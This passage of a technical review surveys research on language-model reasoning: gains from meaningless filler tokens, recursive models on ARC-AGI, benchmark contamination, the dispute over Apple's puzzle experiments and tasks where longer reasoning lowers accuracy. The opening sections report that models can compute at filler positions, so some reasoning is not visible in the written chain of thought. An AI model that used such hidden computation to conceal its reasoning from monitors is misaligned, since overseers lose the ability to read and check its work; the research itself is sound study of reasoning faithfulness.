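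*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes an early version of this test, which used filler of various lengths, up to the length of the longest chain of thought collected for the question. Commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with filler than when they answered immediately. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed that transformers can benefit from filler.

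"Let's Think Dot by Dot" describes a small transformer trained on a puzzle called 3SUM. The model gets a list of entries, such as 01, 10, 73 and 27, and must determine whether any three of them add up to zero in each digit, ignoring tens. Here 10, 73 and 27 do, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both make 10. With filler dots before the answer, the model reached 100 percent accuracy on problems it could not solve without them. Each dot can add one pair of entries, and the next layer can check whether a third entry completes the sum.

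The model can use the dots to compute in parallel, but not to extend a chain of dependent operations, because each dot goes through the same fixed number of layers and no result returns to the first layer as it does in a loop or a written chain of thought. To learn to use the dots, the model also needed training on written solutions that split into independent parts. Training on solutions whose later steps depended on earlier ones did not work.

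Some later models benefit from filler without special training. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, made Claude Opus 4.5 immediately answer 907 mostly easy competition maths problems. Its accuracy rose from 45.2 to 51.0 percent when the numbers from 1 to 300 came between the problem and the answer. Many other models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, gained nothing.

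The prompt included a remark that filler would give the model extra space to process the problem, and this remark alone may have raised the score. When Greenblatt kept the remark but removed the filler, the model scored 45.8 percent. It scored 50.4 percent with the filler and no remark, so the gain came from the filler tokens themselves.

Opus 4.5 solved 90.6 percent of the same problems with a budget of 12,000 tokens for written reasoning. Filler therefore raised accuracy by only about 6 points, compared with about 45 for written reasoning, and counting to 3,000 instead of 300 did not raise it further. Most of this model's gain from written reasoning seems to depend on what it writes.

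Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models on nested arithmetic and four-digit multiplication, using the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. These are the results for six of them:

| Model | Arithmetic: without / with filler (%) | Multiplication: without / with filler (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 / 57.0 | 71.8 / 81.8 |
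| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 / 61.7 | 96.0 / 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 / 32.7 | 70.6 / 77.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 / 14.1 | 77.0 / 82.7 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 / 13.4 | 42.2 / 39.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 / 99.9 | 98.5 / 100.0 |

The benefit varies with both the model and the task. GPT-5.5 had almost no room to improve, so tests of newer models will need harder problems. The largest gain was 30 points, for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, but the researchers could not insert filler into its reply through the API, which may have biased the result.

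A gain from filler shows that extra computation can help without any informative text, but not that the model used a shortcut. The filler is the same for every question, so it contains no information about any particular answer, and the model may be using the extra positions to do the calculation that the question requires.

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found intermediate calculations at filler positions in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy on small systems of equations from 31 to 61 percent. Another task was to add two numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. The logit lens showed the first number at early filler positions, the second at later ones and the sum just before the answer. When DeepSeek answered wrongly, both numbers were still readable but the sum was not.

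They then took pairs of questions that add the same number to different facts, such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93, and copied the states at the filler positions from the first question into the second. The first question's answer typically rose from 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible answers, and in 13 percent of cases the model gave that answer.

In a similar test with sums of two facts, copying only the 12 positions where the first number was readable produced 93 percent of the shift in rank. Copying the other 41 had little effect. The positions where the number was readable therefore influence the answer, although the low rate of complete swaps suggests that the model also relies on information from elsewhere, such as the question.

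Not every gain from filler comes from this kind of calculation. When Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler tokens from receiving any information from the text before them, filler still improved Qwen3-235B's multiplication on prompts without worked examples. The filler positions could not have been working on the question, because they had no access to it. *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025) offers another explanation, that meaningless tokens shift the activations of meaningful ones in a way that makes key information easier to use. On Brauer and colleagues' tasks, by contrast, filler helped only when it came after the question, as expected if the model uses those positions to work on the problem.

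## Small recursive models on ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI is a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles, each with its own rule. In 2025, two small recursive models scored surprisingly well on it: the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which Ren and Liu examined on Sudoku, and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a simpler successor. Other researchers then changed or removed parts of both models, which makes it possible to estimate how much of the gain came from repeated steps at test time and how much from training, voting and data.

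### The tasks and the hidden set

Each task has two or three example pairs of input and output grids, and one or two test inputs. The grids have up to 30 × 30 cells in ten colours. *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the format with a task whose input has two panels separated by a grey column. The output marks the cells filled in both panels, and the solver has to infer this rule from the examples. An answer counts only if every cell is right, and the solver normally gets two attempts.

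ARC-AGI-1, the original version, has 400 training tasks and 400 public evaluation tasks. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, also keeps a "semi-private" set of tasks offline to check whether a system works on tasks its developers have not seen. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder version from 2025.

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that HRM solved 40.3 percent of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks with 27 million parameters. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) reported 44.6 percent for TRM with 7 million. An ordinary transformer of HRM's size, trained on the same data to answer in one pass, scored 21.0 percent, which leaves a gain of about 20 points to explain.

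### An identifier in place of the examples

HRM and TRM never receive a task's example pairs and test input together, whereas a person would look at them all at once. Wang and colleagues split every task into single pairs, and for each pair the model receives the input grid and a learned vector that identifies the puzzle. They also made about 1,000 altered copies of each task by rotating, flipping, shifting and recolouring its grids, and each copy has its own identifier.

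The training data include the evaluation tasks' example pairs but not their test outputs. During training, gradient descent adjusts both the identifier's vector and the shared network until the network turns each example input into the right output. At test time, the model receives the test input with the same identifier. It solves all the altered copies, undoes the alterations and submits the two most common answers.

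Shakhvalieva and colleagues point out that the identifier is the only link between a task's examples and its test input. The model therefore has to learn the rule during training. Its steps at test time could help it carry out a long transformation, but it cannot use them to infer the rule from the examples, which it no longer receives.

The identifiers also make these models larger than their network sizes suggest. In *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning*, Zhao, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) counted about 876,000 identifiers for ARC-AGI-1, each a vector of 512 learned numbers. Together, these vectors contain 448 million numbers, compared with 7 million in TRM's network. When they shortened the vectors to eight numbers in a brief training run, accuracy on ARC-AGI-1's training tasks fell from 49.8 to 38.3 percent.

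### Changing one part at a time

*The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, published by ARC Prize in August 2025, first reports a test of HRM on 100 semi-private tasks. HRM solved 32 percent, compared with 41 percent of the public tasks. The 9-point gap could be partly chance, since the standard error of the difference is about 5.3 points by Miller's formula, which makes the gap 1.7 standard errors. Differences in difficulty could also contribute, because ARC Prize had not matched the two sets. ARC Prize had expected a score of around 10 percent or less if the developers had overfitted HRM to the public tasks. On ARC-AGI-2's semi-private tasks, HRM scored only 2 percent.

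ARC Prize then tested variants of HRM on the public tasks. HRM runs up to 16 outer loops. Each loop runs HRM's two modules several times, produces an answer and passes the internal state to the next loop.

| Change | Effect on the score (points) |
|---|---|
| Two loops instead of one | +13 |
| Training with up to 16 loops instead of one, then testing with one | more than +15 |
| HRM's two modules instead of an ordinary transformer | up to about +5 |
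| Learned halting in training instead of a fixed 16 loops | a few points |
| Adding 560 other tasks to the examples of the 400 evaluation tasks | +10 |

The smaller effects may be noise. Jolicoeur-Martineau reports scores of 35.7 percent for the transformer and 39.0 percent for HRM. Zhao and colleagues found a standard deviation of about 1.8 points between training runs of a related model. If HRM varies as much, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, and a gap of 3.3 points would not be unusual. This variation is much too small to explain the effects of 10 points or more.

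For the third row, ARC Prize replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer and kept the outer loop and the rest of the system. The transformer did nearly as well, which is evidence against the two-module design that Wang and colleagues had modelled on the brain, but not against repeated steps. HRM's modules also did more computation than the transformer, which had the same number of parameters.

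### Loops in training and loops at test time

The second row of the table is the most informative about adaptive computation. According to Jolicoeur-Martineau, HRM scored 19 percent with one loop and 39 percent with the full procedure, a gain of 20 points. If training with up to 16 loops raises the single-loop score by more than 15 points, the trained model would score more than 34 percent with one loop, and the other 15 loops at test time would add fewer than 5 points. More than three quarters of the gain would then come from looping during training.

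Huginn showed the opposite pattern. After one recurrence, it did worse than a control trained with only one. A difference in training probably explains this. HRM uses deep supervision, which measures the error and updates the weights after every loop, so the first loop always learns to produce an answer. Huginn's training rarely required an answer that early.

It is less clear why training on later loops improves the first one. Wang and colleagues describe deep supervision as a form of regularisation, which discourages the network from fitting the training data too closely. The same weights are also trained to improve partly correct answers, which may help with the first attempt. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that recursion helps by reducing overfitting, but has no theory to support this. In either case, these 15 points would come from training with loops, not from longer reasoning at test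 time.

HRM's halting rule decides when to stop working on one training example and move to another. At test time the model runs all 16 loops, so a learned choice of when to stop cannot directly explain any of the test score. Halting may still matter for learning. When Jolicoeur-Martineau removed the halting rule from TRM, generalisation dropped significantly, perhaps because the model spent too long on the same examples.

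Wang and colleagues had themselves reported that extra computation at test time brought minimal gains on ARC-AGI. They explained that solutions generally require only a few transformations. That may be true of the tasks HRM solves, but it cannot explain why HRM fails on the other 60 percent. If training has associated an identifier with the wrong rule, for example, more loops will only keep applying that rule.

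Studies of HRM's internal states have not settled this question. Wang and colleagues decoded the intermediate states on an ARC-AGI-2 task and found that the grid improved gradually, but one example does not show how often later loops are necessary. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) intervenes on HRM's states for other puzzles but leaves out ARC-AGI because its tasks are too varied to give interpretable results.

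### Deeper networks as a control

Extra computation alone cannot explain all of the gain from recursion, because some of it remains when compute is matched. *Universal Reasoning Model* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared a four-layer block, repeated for eight inner loops within one outer loop, with 32 separate layers of the same width. With one attempt per task, the looped network scored 40.0 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and the 32-layer network scored 23.75 percent.

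Easier training might explain the gain from recursion. The deep network had eight times as many parameters in its layers as the recursive one, so it could overfit a small dataset more easily. Another control, with 16 wider layers and the same amount of computation, got nothing right on its first attempt, which suggests that the larger networks trained badly. Gao and colleagues' ordinary eight-layer transformers scored between 6.9 and 10.6 percent, while Shakhvalieva and colleagues' eight-layer control scored 30.75 percent, close to the 32 percent they got from HRM. Because controls vary this much, the measured gain from recursion depends heavily on how well researchers train the control.

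The looped model's score also depends on training. Gao and colleagues kept eight inner loops in a smaller version of their model and changed only how many of the loops received the training signal. The model scored 22.5 percent when only the last loop received it, 39.5 percent when the last five did, and 36.25 percent when all eight did. All three versions did the same computation when they answered, as in Shakhvalieva and colleagues' arithmetic experiment.

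### Votes and recursions in TRM

*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) tested the trained TRM that ARC Prize had used to verify the model's performance, counting one final answer for each of the 400 public tasks. The paper's unit is one recursion of the internal state, which is smaller than ARC Prize's outer loop. This version of TRM used four recursions in training.

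| Test condition | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 altered copies and a vote | 40.00 |
| Original version of the task, no vote | 29.25 |
| Vote, after the first recursion | 38.25 |
| Vote, after the fourth recursion | 40.50 |
| Vote, with a blank identifier | 0.00 |
| Vote, with a random identifier | 0.00 |

The vote added 10.75 points, or 43 tasks, and the last three recursions added 2.25 points. Running the model for up to six recursions added nothing. Roye-Azar and colleagues conclude that this TRM behaves more like a single-pass system with limited correction than a model that reasons in many steps.

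However, they used the vote at every depth, and a vote can hide improvement in the individual runs. Suppose that after the first recursion, 300 of a task's 1,000 copies give the right answer and no wrong answer gets more than 100 votes. The vote is already right, so if 600 copies are right after the fourth recursion, the voted score stays the same even though a single run is twice as likely to succeed. The 2.25 points therefore measure what more recursions add to a system that already votes. Measuring what they add to a single run would require repeating the test without the vote. The same caution applies to ARC Prize's experiments, which kept HRM's vote.

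The vote also combines up to 1,000 separately learned versions of the rule, because each altered copy has its own learned identifier. The errors of these versions are probably less alike than those of successive steps, which would make voting more effective than the averaging in ACT.

ARC Prize found that the number of votes mattered much less than the number of altered copies in training. This may be compatible with the finding by Roye-Azar and colleagues, because they removed the vote completely while ARC Prize only reduced its size, and the first few dozen votes may provide most of the benefit. HRM trained with only 30 altered copies per task came within 4 percent of its best score.

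TRM's dependence on the vote is a weakness under the definition of inference used so far. Recolouring every grid in a task usually doesn't change its difficulty, but TRM solved some tasks in most versions and not in the original. HRM had a similar problem with relabelled Sudokus.

### What a wrong identifier shows

The zeros are weak evidence of a shortcut, because the identifier is the model's only source for the rule. If a researcher combines the grid from a task about filling holes with the identifier of a task about mirror images, a model that has learned both rules perfectly should return the mirror image, which would be scored as wrong. A model that has memorised something narrower would also score zero.

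Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest that the identifier works as a key that retrieves a task-specific program, which the small network then runs. They present this as a hypothesis because they studied only the model's answers. Scoring those answers against the rule that belongs to the wrong identifier would help. If TRM often applied the mirror-image rule correctly to a grid from another task, that would be good evidence that it had learned the rule in a general form.

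With a blank identifier, TRM has only the test grid to work from and gets nothing right. This is evidence against one kind of shortcut, answering from part of the input, which worked well for hypothesis-only classifiers on SNLI. The comparison is imperfect because TRM never trained without task identifiers, so a network trained on test grids alone might solve a few tasks.

### Learning from a task's own examples

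When ARC Prize trained HRM only on the example pairs of the 400 evaluation tasks, it still scored 31 percent. Most of its performance therefore came from training on the tasks it was tested on. ARC Prize does not consider this leakage, because the model never receives the test outputs during training. Every solver is allowed to use the example pairs, and HRM trains on them by gradient descent, whereas a language model would read them in its prompt.

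The 31 percent still includes some learning across tasks, because the model trained on all 400 together. ARC Prize suspected, but did not test, that training on one task at a time would lower the score to about 21 percent, the score of an earlier method that trains this way.

ARC Prize concluded that learning from other tasks had limited benefits, but results from Zhao and colleagues suggest that this depends on the data. They added new example pairs, generated by handwritten programs, for the benchmark's training tasks but not for the evaluation tasks. With the same recursive network and the same kind of identifiers, the score on the public evaluation tasks rose from 60.0 to 78.5 percent. That increase is almost as large as HRM's whole gain from looping, and it did not come from a change in the number of steps. Their complete system reached 84.0 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 46.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2.

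Training on a task's own examples is legitimate, but it makes the model hard to use on new tasks. HRM cannot attempt a puzzle whose identifier it has not trained on. ARC Prize's run on the 100 semi-private tasks took more than nine hours because it combined training and testing.

Researchers have since reduced the compute this adaptation requires. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) reports training a TRM on 1,280 public tasks in advance, for more than 700,000 updates, and then adapting it to competition tasks with 12,500 more. The adapted model solved 6.67 percent of the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Adjusting the whole network worked better than changing the identifiers alone.

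Zhao and colleagues had more success with identifiers that combine separate vectors for the puzzle, the rotation or flip, and the colours. They took a model trained on ARC-AGI-1, froze its shared weights and learned only 512 numbers for each new puzzle. The model solved 39.7 percent of 233 unfamiliar training puzzles from ARC-AGI-2 and 10.8 percent of 114 unfamiliar evaluation puzzles, compared with 19.7 and 4.5 percent with the original identifiers.

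This is better evidence of general procedures than HRM's original score. The frozen network had never trained on the new puzzles, so it must have used operations learned from other tasks, with the 512 numbers selecting or adjusting those operations. But gradient descent still had to find the numbers from the examples, so the recursive steps did not infer the rule here either.

### Models that receive the examples

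A model could be given the example pairs along with the test input, instead of a puzzle identifier. HRM's developers told ARC Prize that this worked well on larger datasets of similar puzzles, but that identifiers did significantly better on ARC-AGI's small dataset. ARC Prize did not check this comparison.

Engdahl and colleagues at Pathway later built BDH-CQ, a recurrent model with 150 million parameters that works without identifiers. It processes the example pairs one at a time, stores information from them in a memory, and then repeatedly updates an internal state to solve the test input. It was not trained on the evaluation tasks' examples, and its weights do not change at test time. It solved 29.5 percent of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 25.2 to 34.2.

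BDH-CQ's score is lower than HRM's 41 percent, but BDH-CQ has to infer each rule while it answers. The scores are not a controlled comparison of the two approaches, because BDH-CQ is larger and was trained on a much broader collection of puzzles, some of them private. Pathway has also not published important details of the architecture and training. The score alone does not show how much the repeated updates contribute.

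Engdahl and colleagues froze the model and then generated new tasks. In one set, the examples defined a random colour code, such as red to blue and green to yellow, which the model had to apply to new sequences. It got all 96 outputs right, with codes of two to eight colours. Since the codes were random, the model must have taken them from the examples.

The model also learned some rules well enough to apply them beyond the range of its examples. After examples in which a line extended by one to three cells, it got all 48 test outputs right at distances of up to eight cells. Sorting bars by height was harder. The examples had two to four bars, and the model was almost always right with up to five. It got 29 of 36 outputs right with six bars, 8 of 24 with seven, and 1 of 24 with eight.

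Engdahl and colleagues tested whether the model was unable to sort eight bars or had failed to extend the rule. They ran another set of 24 eight-bar problems twice. The model solved none when all the examples were short, and 13 when one example also had eight bars. It could therefore sometimes sort eight bars, but only when given an example of that length.

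## Whether gains from longer written reasoning survive on new problems

BDH-CQ could not have memorised the answers to Engdahl and colleagues' newly generated tasks. Large language models, however, are usually tested on published problems, and they train on much of the public web. When such a model scores higher after writing more, the extra tokens may have helped it work out the answer or recite a solution from its training data. New problems can separate these explanations if the same model attempts them with different amounts of reasoning.

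### Effort settings and token budgets

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) lists the typical effort settings as none, low, medium, high, extra high and max. Some models also accept a token budget, which caps the number of reasoning tokens.

A model does not always reason at the length its prompt asks for. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) included a token limit in their prompts to Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba. When they raised the limit from 512 to 16,384 tokens, the model's median reasoning length on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose only from about 3,740 to 3,925 tokens.

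A more exact method is to stop the model after a set number of tokens and make it choose an answer. On 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, Qwen3-14B scored 50.4 percent without reasoning, 60.0 after 512 tokens, 70.8 after 2,048 and 76.6 after 8,192. The content of the tokens mattered, since accuracy fell by 17.8 points when Carlon and colleagues substituted equally long reasoning from another question. Random tokens lowered accuracy less, so part of that fall probably came from misleading content, as in Zhang and colleagues' swaps of written reasoning.

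Both benchmarks are public, however, so these results can't show whether the model was working answers out or remembering them.

### How contamination changes the curve

Contamination means that a model's training data contain the test items or very similar material. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes test-data contamination, where the training data include the test questions or near copies, from task contamination, where they include many practice questions of the same type. For example, a model trained on 10,000 school maths problems may solve the next one by following a familiar pattern, while a model trained on three may have to reason.

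Contamination can raise scores at every budget, and it can also make longer reasoning look more or less useful than it is. Suppose a model gets 40 percent of unfamiliar questions right after short reasoning and 60 percent after long reasoning, and that it has memorised a fifth of the test:

| What the model has memorised | Short reasoning (%) | Long reasoning (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
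| Nothing | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Answers, which it recalls immediately | 52 | 68 | 16 |
| Solutions, which it has to write out | 40 | 68 | 28 |

If the model recalls answers immediately, it scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 52 percent with short reasoning, and the gain from longer reasoning shrinks. If it has instead memorised worked solutions and must write them out to reach the answer, the gain grows. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) makes the general point that contamination confounds measurements of what a reasoning method adds.

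Training on benchmark questions can raise scores substantially. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a Qwen model averaged 53.3 percent on six benchmarks after training on a mixture that included three copies of each, compared with 42.5 percent after training on a similar number of clean examples. Long solutions seem to be harder to memorise. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), recall weakened as solutions got longer, although the largest model tested had only 344 million parameters.

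Comparing a model's accuracy on the original questions with its accuracy on paraphrases can reveal contamination. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) used this method and found that the ranking of models usually stays the same. That is less reassuring for studies of reasoning length, because the gap between short and long reasoning can change even when the ranking doesn't.

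*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without such reasoning. Both models in each pair had the same total number of tokens, which the non-reasoning model could use for more attempts. The two kinds of model did about equally well on MATH-500, a public set of maths problems. The reasoning models did better on the 2024 AIME competition problems, and their lead was larger on the 2025 problems.

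Reasoning may help more on harder problems, or contamination may have hidden some of its benefit on the older tests. People did better on the 2025 problems than on the 2024 ones, so greater difficulty is not an obvious explanation. Contamination may therefore have reduced the measured benefit of reasoning, whereas a sceptic would expect it to inflate that benefit.

### Questions that Qwen could finish from memory

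Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested for contamination more directly. They gave models the first 60 percent of each question and checked how often the model reproduced the rest word for word:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Llama 3.1 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
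| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The high numbers on the older tests suggest that the model had already seen those questions. The zeros on the newer tests don't indicate poor reasoning, since a model can't guess the exact wording of a question it has never seen. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6 percent of the truncated MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4 percent for Llama. The truncated questions serve as a partial-input baseline, like SNLI hypotheses shown without their premises.

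One MATH-500 problem is to count the integers n greater than 1 for which 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. The smaller general model, Qwen2.5-7B, received only the opening words, which don't include 2²⁴. It completed the question and gave the correct answer, 7, with a full solution that a reader who saw nothing else would probably take for reasoning.

Wu and colleagues then wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions with 1 to 20 operations, so that no model could have memorised the problems. With the usual chat format, the Qwen2.5 models' accuracy fell gradually as the number of operations increased.

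Wu and colleagues used these expressions to investigate a surprising earlier finding that reinforcement learning improved Qwen's scores on maths benchmarks even when rewards were given at random rather than for correct answers. They reproduced this on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but Llama gained little or got worse. On new calculations with five or ten operations, random rewards brought no reliable improvement. Rewarding correct answers improved Qwen steadily, until it did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model.

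Apart from contamination, the two sets of problems differ in their answers and scoring. The new calculations have long decimal answers, and Wu and colleagues gave partial credit for close ones. The untrained model also did far better on MATH-500 without the chat format, so much of the gain there came from adapting to that format. Still, the improvement under correct rewards is good evidence that training a model to reason in writing can do more than help it recall solutions. These experiments did not vary the length of reasoning at test time, so they don't show what longer reasoning contributes.

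### Generated problems at several effort levels

*Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) tests this more directly by varying the effort setting on tasks whose theoretical difficulty is known, such as determining whether most of the bits in a string are 1. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.2's accuracy on the harder tasks quickly fell to chance as the problems grew. At every other setting, accuracy was nearly perfect, and the number of reasoning tokens grew in proportion to problem size, in line with the paper's theoretical lower bounds.

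On easier tasks, such as finding the largest number in a list, models could be nearly perfect without reasoning, and they didn't write more when the list was longer. The inference explanation predicts this pattern, with the gain concentrated on problems that need the extra steps. Even with reasoning, though, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on the bit-counting task fell to about 75 percent on long strings.

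*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether answers stay the same when only the wording changes. GPT-5.4 received chains of statements that place one thing in front of or behind another, each in two logically equivalent versions. Going from no reasoning to low effort raised accuracy on the original versions by 20.6 points and the share of pairs with matching answers by 16.8 points. Medium and high effort stayed nearly perfect up to a chain length of 1,024, where low effort gave matching answers on only 78 percent of pairs.

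At a length of 2,048, the model at high effort scored 94 percent on the original wording and 65 percent on the equivalent wording. Longer reasoning extended the range of problems the model could solve, but a model that reliably applied a general procedure would not be so sensitive to wording.

A gain can also be large when the final score is low. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved 81 times as many of 300 logic puzzles at its highest setting as with no reasoning. No model solved more than 81 puzzles (27 percent) in this type of test, so GPT-5.2 must have gone from one puzzle to 81, even though 35 percent of requests at the highest setting failed before returning an answer.

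### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

Because published maths tests were hard to interpret, Shojaee and colleagues used puzzles they could make larger. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the shortest solution.

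On small puzzles, the non-reasoning models did as well as or better than the reasoning models. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both failed completely on large ones. The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but began to write less near the size at which they failed, even though most were well below their token limits. Including the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help.

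Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* presented the results as further evidence that even reasoning models cannot reliably reason beyond their training distribution. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the collapse came mostly from the design of the experiments. His comment makes three main objections:

- Some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of people cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, this is impossible, but the Apple team counted it as a failure.
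- Long solutions may exceed a model's output limit, and some models wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short.
- When Lawsen asked for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, instead of a list of moves, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens.

The objection about impossible puzzles is right, but it does not explain failures on smaller ones, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failure with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. The output limit is a weaker explanation. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens leave room for 12 disks, and most models failed before nine. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that the models ended their answers early rather than running out of room. The program is also weak evidence of reasoning, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and the models had probably memorised a solution.

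Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested two of these objections with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To avoid long outputs, they asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. When they limited River Crossing to solvable puzzles, the number of pairs was a poor measure of difficulty. The model succeeded with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

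The most useful later contribution is an explanation of why accuracy can fall so suddenly. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that small errors in attention add up over a long task until one of them changes an output token. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which an error can plausibly go. For q = 2, it simplifies to:

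accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(r × c²))

Here c is the length of the task. Suppose c is the number of moves in the Tower of Hanoi, and r is such that a model solves 63 percent of puzzles with eight disks:

| Disks | Moves | Predicted accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 98 |
| 8 | 255 | 63 |
| 9 | 511 | 22 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 6 |

Accuracy falls from 98 to 6 percent with three extra disks, even though the model's method stays the same. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with three reasoning models and about 200,000 prompts. The formula fit well in most cases but failed completely in one. It also doesn't explain why the models in the Apple experiments wrote less on the hardest puzzles.

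If small errors are the problem, catching them early should help. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that splits the Tower of Hanoi into single steps and has several model calls vote on each one. It solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes over a million moves, without a mistake. The models could evidently perform each step, but the system's designers divided the task for them.

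Some researchers still describe such failures as a collapse of reasoning, as in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026). A sharp drop alone doesn't show that reasoning collapsed, because accumulated errors also produce one. In the Apple study, reasoning models outperformed non-reasoning models on medium-sized puzzles when both had the same number of tokens. This result is more relevant to the value of longer reasoning, and none of the objections explains it away. But these puzzles are well known, and training on reasoning may have made the models better at recalling the solutions.

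### Tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Longer reasoning can also make a model perform worse. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks to find out when this happens and tested nine models on them: Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4; OpenAI's o3-mini, o4-mini and o3; and the open models Qwen3-32B, QwQ 32B and DeepSeek-R1.

They varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In one, they requested a particular budget or effort level. In the other, they let the model reason freely, collected five answers to each question and ranked them by length.

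The simplest task mentions two objects, such as an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probabilities or pieces of computer code as distractors, and then asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. With the probability distractors, Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time without reasoning, but its accuracy dropped to between 85 and 90 percent as its reasoning got longer. When DeepSeek-R1 reasoned freely about questions with five distractors, its accuracy was about 70 percent for its shortest answers and 30 percent for its longest. OpenAI's o3 was more stable, and with the code distractors it did better at higher effort.

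Another task was to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress, which are plausible but much less informative. Giving the model examples of other students with their grades largely corrected this. The extra reasoning led the model towards a misleading pattern, as the shortcut explanation predicts, but the pattern came from the model's assumptions about students, not from the test set.

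Results need more caution when the model chooses how long to reason. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) discusses a hypothesis that a model writes a short answer when it starts on the right path and a long one when it starts badly and struggles to recover. The longest answers would then be wrong more often even if the extra reasoning helped. On logic puzzles in the style of "who owns the zebra?", for example, all the models did worse on their longer answers when they reasoned freely, but several, including Claude Opus 4, did better overall when Gema and colleagues requested more reasoning.

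The drops when researchers requested longer reasoning are therefore stronger evidence that reasoning itself can lower performance. They seem to be specific to certain tasks, since Gema and colleagues found no such decline on four standard arithmetic benchmarks, including GSM8K and a version of it with irrelevant information added.

*Lost in the Noise* (2026) again ranked answers by length, this time on four other benchmarks. Without distractors, longer answers were more accurate on two benchmarks and less accurate on the other two. With misleading distractors, longer answers were less accurate on all four benchmarks for every model tested. This is only partial confirmation, because difficult questions may again have caused both the length and the mistakes.

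### Better answers or earlier stops

When a low reasoning-effort setting does as well as a high one, it may be making each token more useful or only stopping the model sooner. Carlon and colleagues separated these possibilities with gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open models from OpenAI. They noted the length at which a low- or medium-effort run finished, cut off a high-effort run on the same question at that length, and made both give an answer. The lower-effort answers were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate.

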